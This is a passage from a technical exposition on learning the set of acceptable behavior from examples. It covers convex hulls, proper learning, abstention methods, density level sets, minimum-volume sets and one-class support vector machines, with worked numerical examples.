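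Convex sets in general fail for the same reason. For both classes, the closure of the acceptable examples is their *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull never falsely accepts if *A* is convex, but its false rejection rate depends heavily on the distribution. A new example falls outside the hull of *n* earlier ones exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all *n* + 1. With 350 examples from a standard normal distribution in the plane, the hull has about 10 corners, so on average it rejects about 3% of new acceptable behavior.

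In 100 dimensions, 33,000 acceptable examples are enough to estimate a box but nearly useless for estimating a convex hull. Suppose acceptable behavior follows a standard normal distribution. A new point then lies about 10 units from the origin, but none of the examples is likely to extend more than 4 or 5 units in that direction. The hull therefore rejects nearly all new acceptable behavior.

### Asking for verdicts

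Half-spaces become learnable if the learner can choose points and ask whether they are acceptable. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds even when the learner must never accept an unacceptable point.

In the plane, the method starts from the convex hull of the acceptable examples. If the edge of *A* is slid toward the hull until it touches a corner, the two sides of the hull that meet there can be extended to form a wedge that lies inside *A*. A third line closes the wedge into a triangle that contains all the examples and lies inside *A*. Since *A* is unknown, the learner tries each corner of the hull in turn and queries whether the three corners of the resulting triangle are acceptable. If all three are, so is the whole triangle, because half-planes are convex. The learner can safely output it, and since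 triangles have finite VC dimension, a fixed number of examples keeps false rejections low.

This depends on someone being able to judge any point the learner picks. If each behavior is a list of *d* yes/no answers, the learner can ask only about such lists, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that it then needs more examples and questions than any polynomial in *d*. A half-space can exclude any single list and allow all the others, so the one violation could be almost any of them.

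### When the output must be a candidate

A *proper* learner may only output members of the candidate class. An operator might need a proper learner if the software that enforces the rule accepts only rules of a certain form. Ben-David and colleagues show that this restriction can make a learnable class unlearnable. Suppose the only behaviors are 0, 1 and 2, and *A* is either {0, 1} or {0, 2}. If every acceptable example is 0, an unrestricted learner can output {0}. A proper learner must also accept either 1 or 2, and whichever it accepts could be a common violation.

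Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class is properly learnable from positives alone if and only if it has finite VC dimension and satisfies their condition of *uniform exterior separability*. This condition requires that, for every tolerance η, there is a number *M* such that, for any set of acceptable examples, some list of *M* candidates all contain the examples, and every point outside the closure belongs to at most a fraction η of the list. The same *M* must work for every set of examples. A learner that picks from such a list at random accepts any particular violation with probability at most η.

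This refutes a conjecture that Natarajan made in 1987. He had shown that if a proper learner must never falsely accept, the closure must always be a candidate. He conjectured that this remains necessary when the learner may make some false acceptances.

In the counterexample, behaviors are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The candidates are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, *i*} with *i* at least 3. If the examples include both 1 and 2 but nothing else, the closure is {1, 2}, which is not a candidate. The learner can instead output {1, 2, *i*}, with *i* drawn at random from 1,000 values. The learner then accepts any given violation with probability at most 1/1,000, so false acceptances average at most 0.1% of all behavior. As with a list of prohibitions, this average holds only if users do not seek out the violation that the learner accepts.

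### What a few violations add

Known violations shrink the version space by ruling out candidates that are too large. In the running example, suppose the acceptable examples extend 2.7 units from the origin in each axis direction and the only known violation is at (4, 0). If the candidates are boxes, the right edge of *A* must lie between 2.7 and 4, while the other three edges can be any distance beyond 2.7. Fifty more violations in the same cluster might narrow the range for the right edge, but they would not limit the other three. In 100 dimensions, a box has 200 faces, and a cluster of violations along one axis limits only one of them.

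A violation at (4, 4) would be less informative. It would show that either the right edge or the top edge is less than 4 units from the origin, but not which.

How much a violation rules out depends on the candidate class:

| Candidates | Must be acceptable | Must be a violation, given one at (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned boxes | the smallest enclosing box | every point whose first coordinate is at least 4 |
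| Convex sets | the convex hull | a cone that starts at (4, 0) and opens away from the hull |
| All sets | the examples themselves | (4, 0) itself |

The cone consists of the points behind (4, 0) as seen from the acceptable examples. If such a point were acceptable, (4, 0) would lie between two acceptable points and would have to be acceptable too. If the hull is roughly a disk of radius 2.7, the cone is about 85° wide. Far from the origin, it covers about a quarter of all directions and leaves the other three quarters undetermined.

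Violations can add much more when they are plentiful and varied. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies models that must learn to produce all the unseen strings of an unknown language and nothing outside it. For most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models cannot do this from valid strings alone. It is possible for any countable collection when invalid strings are also provided. That result concerns samples that grow without limit, rather than a few similar violations.

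### Abstaining where candidates disagree

A learner can accept behavior that every candidate in the version space contains, reject behavior that none of them contains, and abstain on the rest, perhaps by sending those cases to a person. If *A* is in the class, every acceptance and rejection is then correct, but the learner may abstain on most behavior.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, reduce this cost by accepting a small rate of error. Their method, Rejectron, takes *n* labeled examples from a training distribution *P* and *n* unlabeled examples from a distribution *Q* of behavior in use, which may be completely different. It works as follows:

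1. Choose a candidate *h* that fits the labeled examples.
2. Look for another candidate that agrees with *h* on every labeled example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the unlabeled ones, leaving out those on which the method already abstains.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose *h* is a tall box that wrongly accepts the unseen cluster around (0, 4). A shorter box agrees with *h* on all the labeled examples but excludes the cluster. Once enough of the unlabeled behavior falls in the cluster, the method abstains there. The general proof uses the same idea. *A* is a candidate that agrees with *h* on every labeled example, so if *h* were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the unlabeled examples, step 2 would find a disagreement and the method would not stop.

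With probability at least 1 − δ, the method gives wrong verdicts on at most 2ε\* of behavior from *Q* and abstains on at most ε\* of behavior from *P*, where

ε\* = √(8*D* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*.

The guarantee holds for any *Q*, as long as *A* is in the class and stays the same between training and use. For boxes in the plane with δ = 0.05, bringing ε\* down to 0.05 takes about 165,000 labeled examples and as many unlabeled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, errors and abstentions together cannot fall faster than in proportion to √(*D*/*n*), even with unlimited unlabeled data.

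The limit on abstention applies only to behavior like that in training. On *Q*, the method may abstain at a rate of up to ε\* plus the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. If the two distributions do not overlap, that distance is 1, so the guarantee allows the method to abstain on all behavior in use.

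A guarantee this general requires the unlabeled data, as *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) also notes. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate why with intervals on a line. If all the labeled examples are violations, a small acceptable interval could lie in any gap between them. Without unlabeled data, a learner can avoid errors only by abstaining in every gap, including on ordinary behavior. Unlabeled data let it abstain only in gaps where behavior is concentrated and reject everything else, though it then makes a few errors.

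SelectiveNet is a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain. In an experiment with handwritten letters, it had an error rate of 0.81% on a test in which half the letters were capitals, which it had not seen in training. Its error rate was 76.78% on another test, in which half the letters were nearly identical copies of a few that a separate classifier had misread.

### Testing whether the true set is a candidate

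Most of these guarantees assume that *A* belongs to the candidate class. A single correctly labeled violation inside the closure of the acceptable examples refutes this assumption, because no candidate then fits the data.

This test is weak when the known violations are unrepresentative. Suppose *A* is L-shaped, a square with its upper right quarter missing. The smallest box around the acceptable examples is then roughly the whole square, and it wrongly accepts everything in the missing quarter. But the known violations around (4, 0) all lie outside the box, so the box still passes the test.

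The limit on the learned box's false rejection rate holds for any distribution of acceptable behavior, whether or not *A* is a box. The learned box will therefore pass a test on new acceptable examples even if it accepts many violations.

Behavior in the empty quarter could be prohibited, or it could be permitted but rare. The lack of examples there shows only that acceptable behavior is not spread evenly over the square. If it were, the chance that none of the 350 examples fell in that quarter would be about 1 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Determining whether the missing behavior is prohibited would require verdicts on behavior from that quarter.

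A learner can make the assumption safer by choosing a larger class, such as convex sets instead of boxes. The L-shape would still violate the assumption, though, and a larger class usually gives a smaller closure and more false rejections. If the class contains all sets, the assumption is certainly true, but the closure contains only the examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a class that is only approximately correct, meaning that its best candidate errs at a rate of up to η in both training and use. They prove that no method can then guarantee that its error rate in use and its abstention rate on familiar behavior are both below √(η/8). If η is 1%, that limit is about 3.5%.

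## Density level sets and minimum-volume sets

The closure relies on an assumption about the shape of *A*. A learner that knows nothing about the shape can instead assume that acceptable behavior is concentrated and that violations occur where acceptable behavior is sparse. It then estimates *A* as the region where acceptable behavior is densest, which it can find without any known violations.

### Density, volume and the two sets

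A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on a choice of volume. The *reference measure* µ makes that choice by giving every region *G* a size µ(*G*). It can be ordinary area or volume, or a background distribution spread over the whole behavior space. Let P(*G*) be the probability that an acceptable behavior falls in *G*. The density *h* relative to µ is the function for which

P(*G*) = ∫<sub>*G*</sub> *h*(*x*) dµ(*x*) for every region *G*.

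The *density level set* at threshold ρ is *L* = { *x* : *h*(*x*) > ρ }.

Scott and Nowak (2006) study the closely related *minimum-volume set* in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*. The minimum-volume set of mass α has the smallest µ(*G*) among all regions *G* with P(*G*) ≥ α. An operator chooses the share of acceptable behavior to keep, such as 95%, rather than a density threshold.

Every level set *L* is a minimum-volume set for its own mass. Suppose another region *G* holds at least as much acceptable behavior as *L*. Then the part of *G* outside *L* holds at least as much as the part of *L* outside *G*. The density is at most ρ in the first part and above ρ in the second, so the first part has at least as much volume. Since *G* and *L* share the rest of their volume, *G* is at least as large as *L*.

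A minimum-volume set may not be a level set if the density is flat. If acceptable behavior is uniform on a square, any part of the square with 95% of its area is a minimum-volume set of mass 95%, but the only level sets are the whole square and the empty set. The two kinds of set coincide, up to a region of zero volume, when the density equals the threshold only on a region of zero volume.

In the running example, the density depends only on the distance from the origin, so its level sets are disks. A disk of radius *r* leaves out a fraction e<sup>−*r*²/2</sup> of acceptable behavior, which is 5% at *r* = √(2 ln 20), or about 2.45.

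Scott and Nowak prefer to fix the mass rather than the density threshold, because the threshold depends on arbitrary details of µ. If µ is uniform on a square of side 20 around the origin, the disk of radius 2.45 is the level set at ρ = 3.18. Doubling the side to 40 quadruples every density value, and the same threshold then gives a disk of radius 2.96 that holds 98.75% of acceptable behavior. The minimum-volume set of mass 95% is the disk of radius 2.45 in both cases.

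De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo (2012) point out in *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* that a distribution has no density relative to ordinary volume when the data lie on a lower-dimensional set, such as a curve in the plane. The curve has zero area, so the density level set is undefined.

### When a level set is compact

With ordinary volume as the reference, a level set always has finite volume. The density is at least ρ throughout the set, so ρµ(*L*) is at most P(*L*), which is at most 1. But the set can still be unbounded, for example if the density has an endless row of ever narrower spikes, each higher than ρ, that runs off to infinity. If the density is continuous and falls to zero far from the origin, as the normal density does, the set where *h*(*x*) ≥ ρ is closed and bounded, and therefore compact. Some theorems assume compactness, including those of Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves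 (2019) in *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*.

With other reference measures, the level set can be unbounded even when acceptable behavior is normally distributed. Suppose µ is the distribution of the known violations, a normal distribution with unit variance centered at (4, 0). The density of acceptable behavior relative to µ is then exp(8 − 4*x*<sub>1</sub>), where *x*<sub>1</sub> is the first coordinate. At ρ = 1, the level set is the half-plane where *x*<sub>1</sub> is less than 2, which is essentially the region left by the single prohibition considered earlier.

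### Estimating the set from examples

The most direct method is *plug-in* estimation. The learner estimates the density, usually by averaging small bumps centered on the examples (a kernel density estimate), and keeps the points where the estimate exceeds the threshold. Rigollet and Vert (2009) note in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* that the learner needs to estimate the density only once and can then apply any threshold.

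A second method skips the density and scores whole regions by their *excess mass*,

*H*(*G*) = P(*G*) − ρµ(*G*).

This equals the integral of *h* − ρ over *G*, so the best region includes every point where *h* exceeds ρ and excludes every point where *h* is below ρ. The learner replaces P(*G*) with the fraction of examples in *G* and maximizes the score over a class of candidate regions. In *On Nonparametric Estimation of Density Level Sets*, Tsybakov (1997) applied the idea locally, fitting pieces of the boundary with polynomials, and proved that the error shrinks as fast as possible for boundaries of a given smoothness.

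Minimum-volume estimation also searches a class of candidates. Scott and Nowak's basic rule chooses the smallest candidate that contains at least a fraction α − φ of the examples, where φ allows for sampling error. For candidates of VC dimension *V*, they use

φ = √(32(*V* ln *n* + ln(8/δ))/*n*).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set is no larger than the smallest candidate that truly has mass α, and its mass is at least α − 2φ. This holds for every distribution of acceptable behavior, but the bound is conservative. For disks in the plane, which have VC dimension 3, guaranteeing a mass of even 85% with α = 95% and δ = 5% requires about 570,000 examples.

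An operator who cares more about false rejections can instead require the set to contain a fraction α + φ of the examples. The set then has mass at least α with probability 1 − δ, but its volume is larger. An earlier estimator by the statistician Wolfgang Polonik sets the required fraction to α. The smallest enclosing box from the previous section is a special case of Polonik's estimator, with boxes as the candidate sets and α = 1.

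### Classification against a background

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel's framework turns the search for a level set into ordinary two-class classification. It requires a µ that is a probability distribution, so that a computer can draw artificial points from it. The procedure is:

1. Label the acceptable examples +1.
2. Draw background points from µ and label them −1, whatever they look like.
3. Give the examples a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the background points a total weight of ρ/(1 + ρ).
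4. Train a classifier to separate the two groups, and accept what it labels +1.

With these weights, the probability that a point at *x* is a real example rather than a background point is

η(*x*) = *h*(*x*) / (*h*(*x*) + ρ).

This is above one half exactly when *h*(*x*) > ρ. The classifier with the lowest possible error therefore accepts exactly the level set, apart from differences of zero volume. Some background points fall among the acceptable examples, but they don't change this result, because the examples outweigh them wherever the density is above ρ.

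The weighted error of a region *G*, known as its risk, is

*R*(*G*) = (1 − P(*G*))/(1 + ρ) + ρµ(*G*)/(1 + ρ).

The first term counts rejected examples and the second counts accepted background. Rearranging gives *H*(*G*) = 1 − (1 + ρ)*R*(*G*), so minimizing this risk is the same as maximizing the excess mass. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that the risk of a support vector machine trained this way approaches the minimum as the sample grows. This holds for any distribution with a density relative to µ, provided that the behavior space is compact and the kernel is flexible enough.

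Unlike the symmetric difference, the risk can be estimated from held-out examples and fresh background points. In the running example, with µ uniform on the square of side 20 and ρ = 3.18, the disk of radius 2.45 has a risk of 0.048. The half-plane *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 2 rejects 2.3% of acceptable behavior, less than the disk does, but it accepts 60% of the background, so its risk is 0.46.

Steinwart and colleagues tested the method on 16 months of traffic from one computer, summarized in 12 measurements per hour. With a uniform background, their support vector machine and a mixture of normal distributions had much lower risk at nearly all thresholds than a one-class support vector machine or a single normal distribution. These risks show how tightly each method enclosed ordinary traffic, but the test contained no labeled intrusions.

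*Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) uses artificial points to find minimum-volume sets. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mixes known violations into the artificial background points and trains neural networks.

The background µ stands in for the missing violations. Scott and Nowak observe that a minimum-volume set gives the most powerful test of whether a point came from P or from µ, so if violations follow µ, no other set with the same false rejection rate accepts fewer of them. This guarantee does not hold if violations follow another distribution. Steinwart and colleagues warn that a method can have nearly the lowest possible risk against µ and still separate real violations from normal behavior very poorly.

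In *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010) show that when an adversary chooses the violations, a learner can do better by rejecting some behavior at random. In an extreme case, an adversary who knows the disk of radius 2.45 can always pick a point inside it, so the disk catches no violations. A rule that rejects each behavior with probability 5% has the same false rejection rate and catches 5% of violations on average, wherever the adversary places them.

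### Error rates and dimension

How fast an estimate improves depends partly on how steeply the density crosses the threshold. Where it is nearly flat, a small error in the density moves the boundary a long way. The usual *noise condition* limits how much of the space lies near the threshold:

µ({ *x* : |*h*(*x*) − ρ| ≤ *t* }) ≤ *Ct*<sup>*q*</sup> for all small *t*, with some constant *C*.

A larger *q* means a sharper boundary. In the running example *q* is 1, because the points whose density is within *t* of the threshold form a ring whose width is proportional to *t*. Under this condition, Steinwart and colleagues bound the symmetric difference µ(*Â* Δ *L*) by a constant times the excess risk (the risk minus the minimum risk) raised to the power *q*/(1 + *q*). With *q* = 1, cutting the excess risk by a factor of 100 cuts the bound by a factor of 10.

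For plug-in estimates with ordinary volume as µ, Rigollet and Vert prove that the expected symmetric difference shrinks in proportion to

(log *n*/*n*)<sup>*q*β/(2β + *d*)</sup>,

where β measures the smoothness of the density near the threshold and *q*β is at most 1. They also prove that no estimator has a better worst-case rate over densities of this kind. If *q* and β are both 1, the exponent is 1/(*d* + 2). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error then takes 16 times as many examples in the plane, 4,096 times as many in 10 dimensions and about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> times as many in 100 dimensions.

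Stronger assumptions improve the rate. Scott and Nowak estimate sets with decision trees and measure error as excess volume plus missing mass. If the boundary is reasonably smooth, the error shrinks like (log *n*/*n*)<sup>1/*d*</sup>. If the density depends on only *d*′ ≥ 2 of the *d* measurements, the exponent improves to 1/*d*′, even if the relevant measurements aren't identified in advance. If acceptable behavior is known to follow a normal distribution, a learner has to estimate only the mean and covariance matrix, and four times as many examples halve the error in any fixed dimension. In 100 dimensions, that means estimating 5,150 numbers, which is feasible.

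An estimate can also have a small symmetric difference but a large local error. For example, the correct disk plus a hair-thin spike 100 units long has almost the right area. Singh, Scott and Nowak (2009), in *Adaptive Hausdorff Estimation of Density Level Sets*, therefore study the Hausdorff error, the greatest distance from any point of either set to the other set. In this example, it is about 100.

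Artificial background points also become less useful in high dimensions. In a 100-dimensional cube of side 20, fewer than one in 10<sup>64</sup> uniformly distributed background points falls inside the ball that holds 95% of a standard normal distribution. A training set of any realistic size would therefore contain no background points near the boundary that the classifier has to find.

### The running example in more dimensions

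Suppose that each violation cluster has the same unit variance as acceptable behavior. About 96% of the violations around (4, 0) then fall outside the disk of radius 2.45 and are detected. Because the disk is symmetric, the same share is detected around each of the three unseen centers.

The same construction is much weaker in higher dimensions. In the table, the violations are still centered 4 units from the origin, and "typical distance" means the root-mean-square distance.

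| Dimensions | Radius of the 95% ball | Typical distance, acceptable | Typical distance, violations | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 96% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 100 | 11.15 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 32.78 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 10% |

These figures assume that the learner knows the distribution exactly, so more examples would not improve them. Each coordinate adds a random amount, about 1 on average, to a point's squared distance from the origin, while the shift of 4 units adds only 16 in total. In 100 dimensions, the random variation has a standard deviation of about 14, nearly as large as the shift's contribution, so the shift is hard to detect. Violations there would have to be centered about 7.6 units away to be caught 96% of the time.

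A learner given the direction of the violations could do much better. A rule that rejects every point whose first coordinate exceeds 1.645 has the same 5% false rejection rate and catches 99% of the violations around (4, 0), in any number of dimensions. But it catches only 5% of those around (0, 4) and almost none around (−4, 0).

### Typical is not the same as acceptable

A level set contains common behavior, which may not be the same as acceptable behavior. Suppose that 2% of acceptable behavior in the plane comes from an unusual group of users and forms its own cluster, 10 units from the rest and with the same spread. The 95% level set rejects that entire group and about 3% of everyone else's acceptable behavior. The overall false rejection rate is 5%, but 40% of the false rejections fall on this group. The level set would entirely reject any such group that makes up less than 2.5% of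 acceptable behavior.

Suppose instead that the distant cluster consists of violations left in the training data and makes up 10% of the examples. The 95% level set accepts about three quarters of these violations. The density reflects how common each group is, so only labels or other outside knowledge can show which group is acceptable.

In high dimensions, points from a distribution may rarely fall where its density is highest. The density of a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution is highest at the origin, but only about one point in 10<sup>15</sup> lies within 5 units of it. The 95% ball therefore accepts a violation near the origin, even though acceptable behavior almost never occurs there. An alternative is to accept only points whose log density is close to the average log density. Here, a shell between 8.6 and 11.4 units from the origin holds 95% of acceptable behavior and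 excludes the center. However, it rejects only about 20% of the violations in the table's 100-dimensional case, compared with 29% for the ball.

The level set also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the logarithm of payment size is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the median payment is $50. The 95% level set runs from about $7 to $355 if computed on the logarithm, and from about $1.30 to $259 if computed on the dollar amount. A $300 payment is acceptable according to the first set and a violation according to the second, although both are computed from the exact density of the same payments.

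Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a change of coordinates can change how points rank by density. For an invertible change of coordinates *z* = *f*(*x*) on a line, the new density is the old density divided by |*f*′(*x*)|, so density falls where *f* stretches the line and rises where *f* compresses it. They prove that, in any number of dimensions, stretching a single coordinate can give the points almost any chosen densities, and so almost any ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution the same.

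Few analysts would choose such contrived coordinates, and some coordinate changes do little harm. In polar coordinates, the running example's 95% set becomes a ring between 0.11 and 2.50 units from the origin. This ring excludes the center, where the original density was highest, but it still excludes about 95% of the violations at distance 4. The payment example shows that an ordinary choice of coordinates can matter more.

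Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the density of acceptable behavior by the density of a chosen background distribution. A change of coordinates rescales both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For payments, an analyst would choose one background, such as amounts spread evenly in dollars, and keep the same distribution when switching to logarithms. The analyst still has to decide how violations are likely to be distributed, and the acceptable examples do not determine this.

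## One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine is a method for finding the region where acceptable behavior is concentrated without first estimating its density. With the usual settings, it returns a bounded set from acceptable examples alone, while a short list of half-space prohibitions cannot bound the set. The set is bounded because of the kernel, and a different kernel can give an unbounded set from the same examples.

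### Kernels

The similarity score that a kernel gives two behaviors, *k*(*x*, *x*′), equals the dot product Φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*′), where Φ maps each behavior to a point in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. An algorithm that needs only dot products can therefore work in the feature space without ever computing Φ. The linear kernel is the ordinary dot product *x* · *x*′. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

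*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖² / (2σ²)).

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)), equals 1 for identical behaviors, 0.61 for behaviors one width σ apart and 0.01 for behaviors three widths apart. Some papers omit the 2, which makes the kernel narrower for the same σ.

### The optimization problem

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, map *n* examples into the feature space and look for a hyperplane that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. The method minimizes

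½‖*w*‖² − τ + (1/(ν*n*)) Σ ξ<sub>i</sub>

subject to *w* · Φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ τ − ξ<sub>i</sub> and ξ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 for every example. The vector *w* gives the hyperplane's direction, and τ/‖*w*‖ is its distance from the origin. The slack ξ<sub>i</sub> measures how far example *i* falls on the wrong side. The user chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1.

In practice, software solves the equivalent *dual* problem, which has one weight γ<sub>i</sub> per example and uses only kernel values. It minimizes

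½ Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> γ<sub>i</sub>γ<sub>j</sub> *k*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>)

subject to 0 ≤ γ<sub>i</sub> ≤ 1/(ν*n*) and Σ γ<sub>i</sub> = 1. A behavior *x* then has the score *s*(*x*) = Σ γ<sub>i</sub> *k*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*), and the learned set *Â* contains every behavior whose score is at least τ. Examples with positive weight are called support vectors. They lie on or outside the boundary, and the rest have no effect on the score.

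The limits on the weights explain what ν means. Every example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(ν*n*), and the weights sum to 1, so at most ν*n* examples can be outside. At least ν*n* examples must be support vectors, because the weights of fewer examples could not sum to 1. With 350 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 17 examples are outside the boundary and at least 18 are support vectors.

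This *ν-property* applies to the training examples, and the false rejection rate on new behavior can be much higher than the fraction of training examples left out. The two rates converge as *n* grows with the kernel held fixed, and both approach ν if the acceptable examples are independent draws from a distribution with a density and the kernel is analytic and not constant. Neither result covers false acceptances.

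Moguerza and Muñoz (2006), in *Rejoinder*, interpret the score as an estimate of a function that ranks points in the same order as their density. Such a function is enough to find the least typical fraction ν of the examples, so a learner doesn't need the density itself.

### Support vector data description

David Tax and Robert Duin's *support vector data description* encloses the examples in a ball instead. It looks for a center *c* and radius *R* in the feature space that minimize

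*R*² + (1/(ν*n*)) Σ ξ<sub>i</sub>

subject to ‖Φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *c*‖² ≤ *R*² + ξ<sub>i</sub> and ξ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0.

Data description and the one-class support vector machine give the same set whenever *k*(*x*, *x*) is the same for every *x*, as it is for the Gaussian kernel. All behaviors then map to points on one sphere around the origin, and the part of that sphere inside a ball is also the part on one side of some hyperplane. With the linear kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*) is ‖*x*‖², which varies with *x*, so data description returns a ball in the behavior space while the one-class support vector machine returns a half-space.

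### Where boundedness comes from

With a Gaussian kernel, the score falls to zero far from the data. If the nearest example is at distance *D*, every kernel value is at most exp(−*D*²/(2σ²)), and so is the score, because the weights sum to 1. The threshold τ is positive, so every accepted behavior lies within

σ √(2 ln(1/τ))

of some example. For τ = 0.1, that is 2.1 widths. The learned set is therefore bounded for any examples whatever, including examples of a kind of behavior that is acceptable without limit. If every payment above $10 were acceptable, the method would still return an upper limit.

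Two examples on a line, at −1 and 1, show how much the learned set depends on the kernel's width. By symmetry, each example has weight ½. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the threshold is the score at either example, ½(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>) = 0.568. The midpoint scores e<sup>−1/2</sup> = 0.607, so it is acceptable, and the learned set is the whole interval from −1 to 1. With width 0.5, the threshold is 0.5002 but the midpoint scores only e<sup>−2</sup> = 0.135. The learned set is then two intervals, each about 0.0013 wide, extending inward from the examples. The set splits in two when the width falls below about 0.91.

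| Kernel | Accepted set, given examples at −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Linear | the whole line |
| Gaussian, width 1 | the interval from −1 to 1 |
| Gaussian, width 0.5 | two slivers next to the examples |
| Abel, exp(−\|*x* − *x*′\|/σ), any width | the two examples and nothing else |

With the linear kernel, the two examples cancel, so *w* and τ are both zero and every point passes. If the examples were at 1 and 3, the learned set would be every number from 1 upward. All four results include both examples, and nothing in the data favors one result over another.

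The Abel kernel does badly here but has an advantage in a method by De Vito and colleagues, which estimates the support of a distribution, roughly the smallest closed set that holds all its probability. The estimator converges to the support if the behavior space is compact and the kernel *separates* the support. A kernel separates a set if, for every point outside the set, some function in the kernel's function space is zero throughout the set but not at that point. The linear kernel separates a line through the origin but not a segment of that line, because a linear function that is zero on the segment is zero on the whole line. Unlike the Gaussian kernel, the Abel kernel separates every closed set. A kernel's suitability therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on the set.

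### What the method converges to

Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, proved that the method can recover density level sets. They use a Gaussian kernel rescaled to integrate to 1, and a penalty λ on the complexity of the score function in place of ν. As the number of examples goes to infinity, the width goes to zero and λ stays fixed, the score function converges to

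min( *h*(*x*)/(2λ), 1 ),

where *h* is the density of acceptable behavior relative to ordinary volume. The limit follows the density where it is below 2λ and is flat where it is higher. Cutting the score at a suitable height therefore recovers any level set with a density threshold below 2λ.

The fixed λ is unusual, since most consistency proofs for support vector machines let the penalty shrink to zero as data accumulate. Vert and Vert point out that the penalty cannot do so in the one-class method.

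The kernel width σ has to shrink as the number of examples *n* grows, because a kernel of fixed width blurs any detail smaller than that width. If it shrinks too fast, few examples lie within a width of each other, and the learned set breaks up into slivers, as in the two-point case. The number of examples within one width of a typical point is roughly proportional to *n*σ<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Halving the width while keeping this number constant takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions and about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many in 100 dimensions.

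Even with unlimited data, the one-class support vector machine converges to a level set rather than to *A*. Ruff and colleagues note that the method implicitly treats violations as spread uniformly over the behavior space. If they are not, this convergence guarantees nothing about false acceptances.

### Choosing the width and the threshold

With a very narrow kernel, the learned set contains every training example but rejects almost all new acceptable behavior. If σ is so small that the 350 examples have nearly zero similarity to each other, each example gets a weight of about 1/350. The threshold is also about 1/350, so no example is outside the boundary. But the learned set covers only a tiny region around each example, and new acceptable behavior rarely falls within one of these regions.

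A very wide kernel has the opposite fault. When σ is much larger than the distances between examples, the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − ‖*x* − *x*′‖²/(2σ²), and the learned set approaches the ball that data description finds with a linear kernel. A ball suits the running example, where the right level set is a disk. But if the examples form two separate clusters, the ball also includes the empty space between them.

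Held-out acceptable examples can expose a kernel that is too narrow, but they can't expose one that is too wide, because a larger set rejects less of everything. Some measure of size has to count against it. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, use volume. To find the smallest set that holds 95% of acceptable behavior, they proceed as follows:

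1. Randomly choose 80% of the examples for training and hold out the rest.
2. For each candidate width, train with ν = 0.4 and discard the resulting threshold.
3. Set new thresholds at which the learned set holds between 91% and 99% of the held-out examples, and estimate the volume of each set from 10,000 uniformly distributed points.
4. Choose the width with the smallest volumes over this range, and use its 95% threshold.

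They repeat this with several random splits and average the results.

With ν = 0.05, the natural setting for a 95% set, the score depends mainly on the few examples at the edge. With ν = 1, all examples have equal weight and the score becomes a kernel density estimate. With ν = 0.4, at least 40% of the examples have positive weight, and the score still tracks the density near the boundary while needing less computation than with ν = 1. Moving only the threshold also makes the sets nested, whereas retraining with a smaller ν might produce a looser set that rejects something the stricter one accepted.

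Thomas and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 points from two normal clusters, measuring error as the symmetric difference between the estimated and true sets. They gave the standard method an advantage by using the true set to choose its width, but the calibrated method still did better over a wide range of its own widths. With 500 points, the calibrated method performed about as well as a thresholded kernel density estimate in 2 and 3 dimensions, and better in 4 to 8.

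The procedure works only up to about 10 dimensions, because it estimates volume from uniformly sampled points, and in higher dimensions almost none of them land inside the learned set. It chooses the kernel width that minimizes the area under the curve of volume against mass, which is the same as choosing the width whose score best distinguishes acceptable behavior from uniformly distributed violations.

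### Data description with known violations

Tax and Duin's method can also use known violations, by requiring them to lie outside the ball. With index *i* for acceptable examples and *l* for known violations, it minimizes

*R*² + *C*<sub>1</sub> Σ ξ<sub>i</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub> Σ ξ<sub>l</sub>

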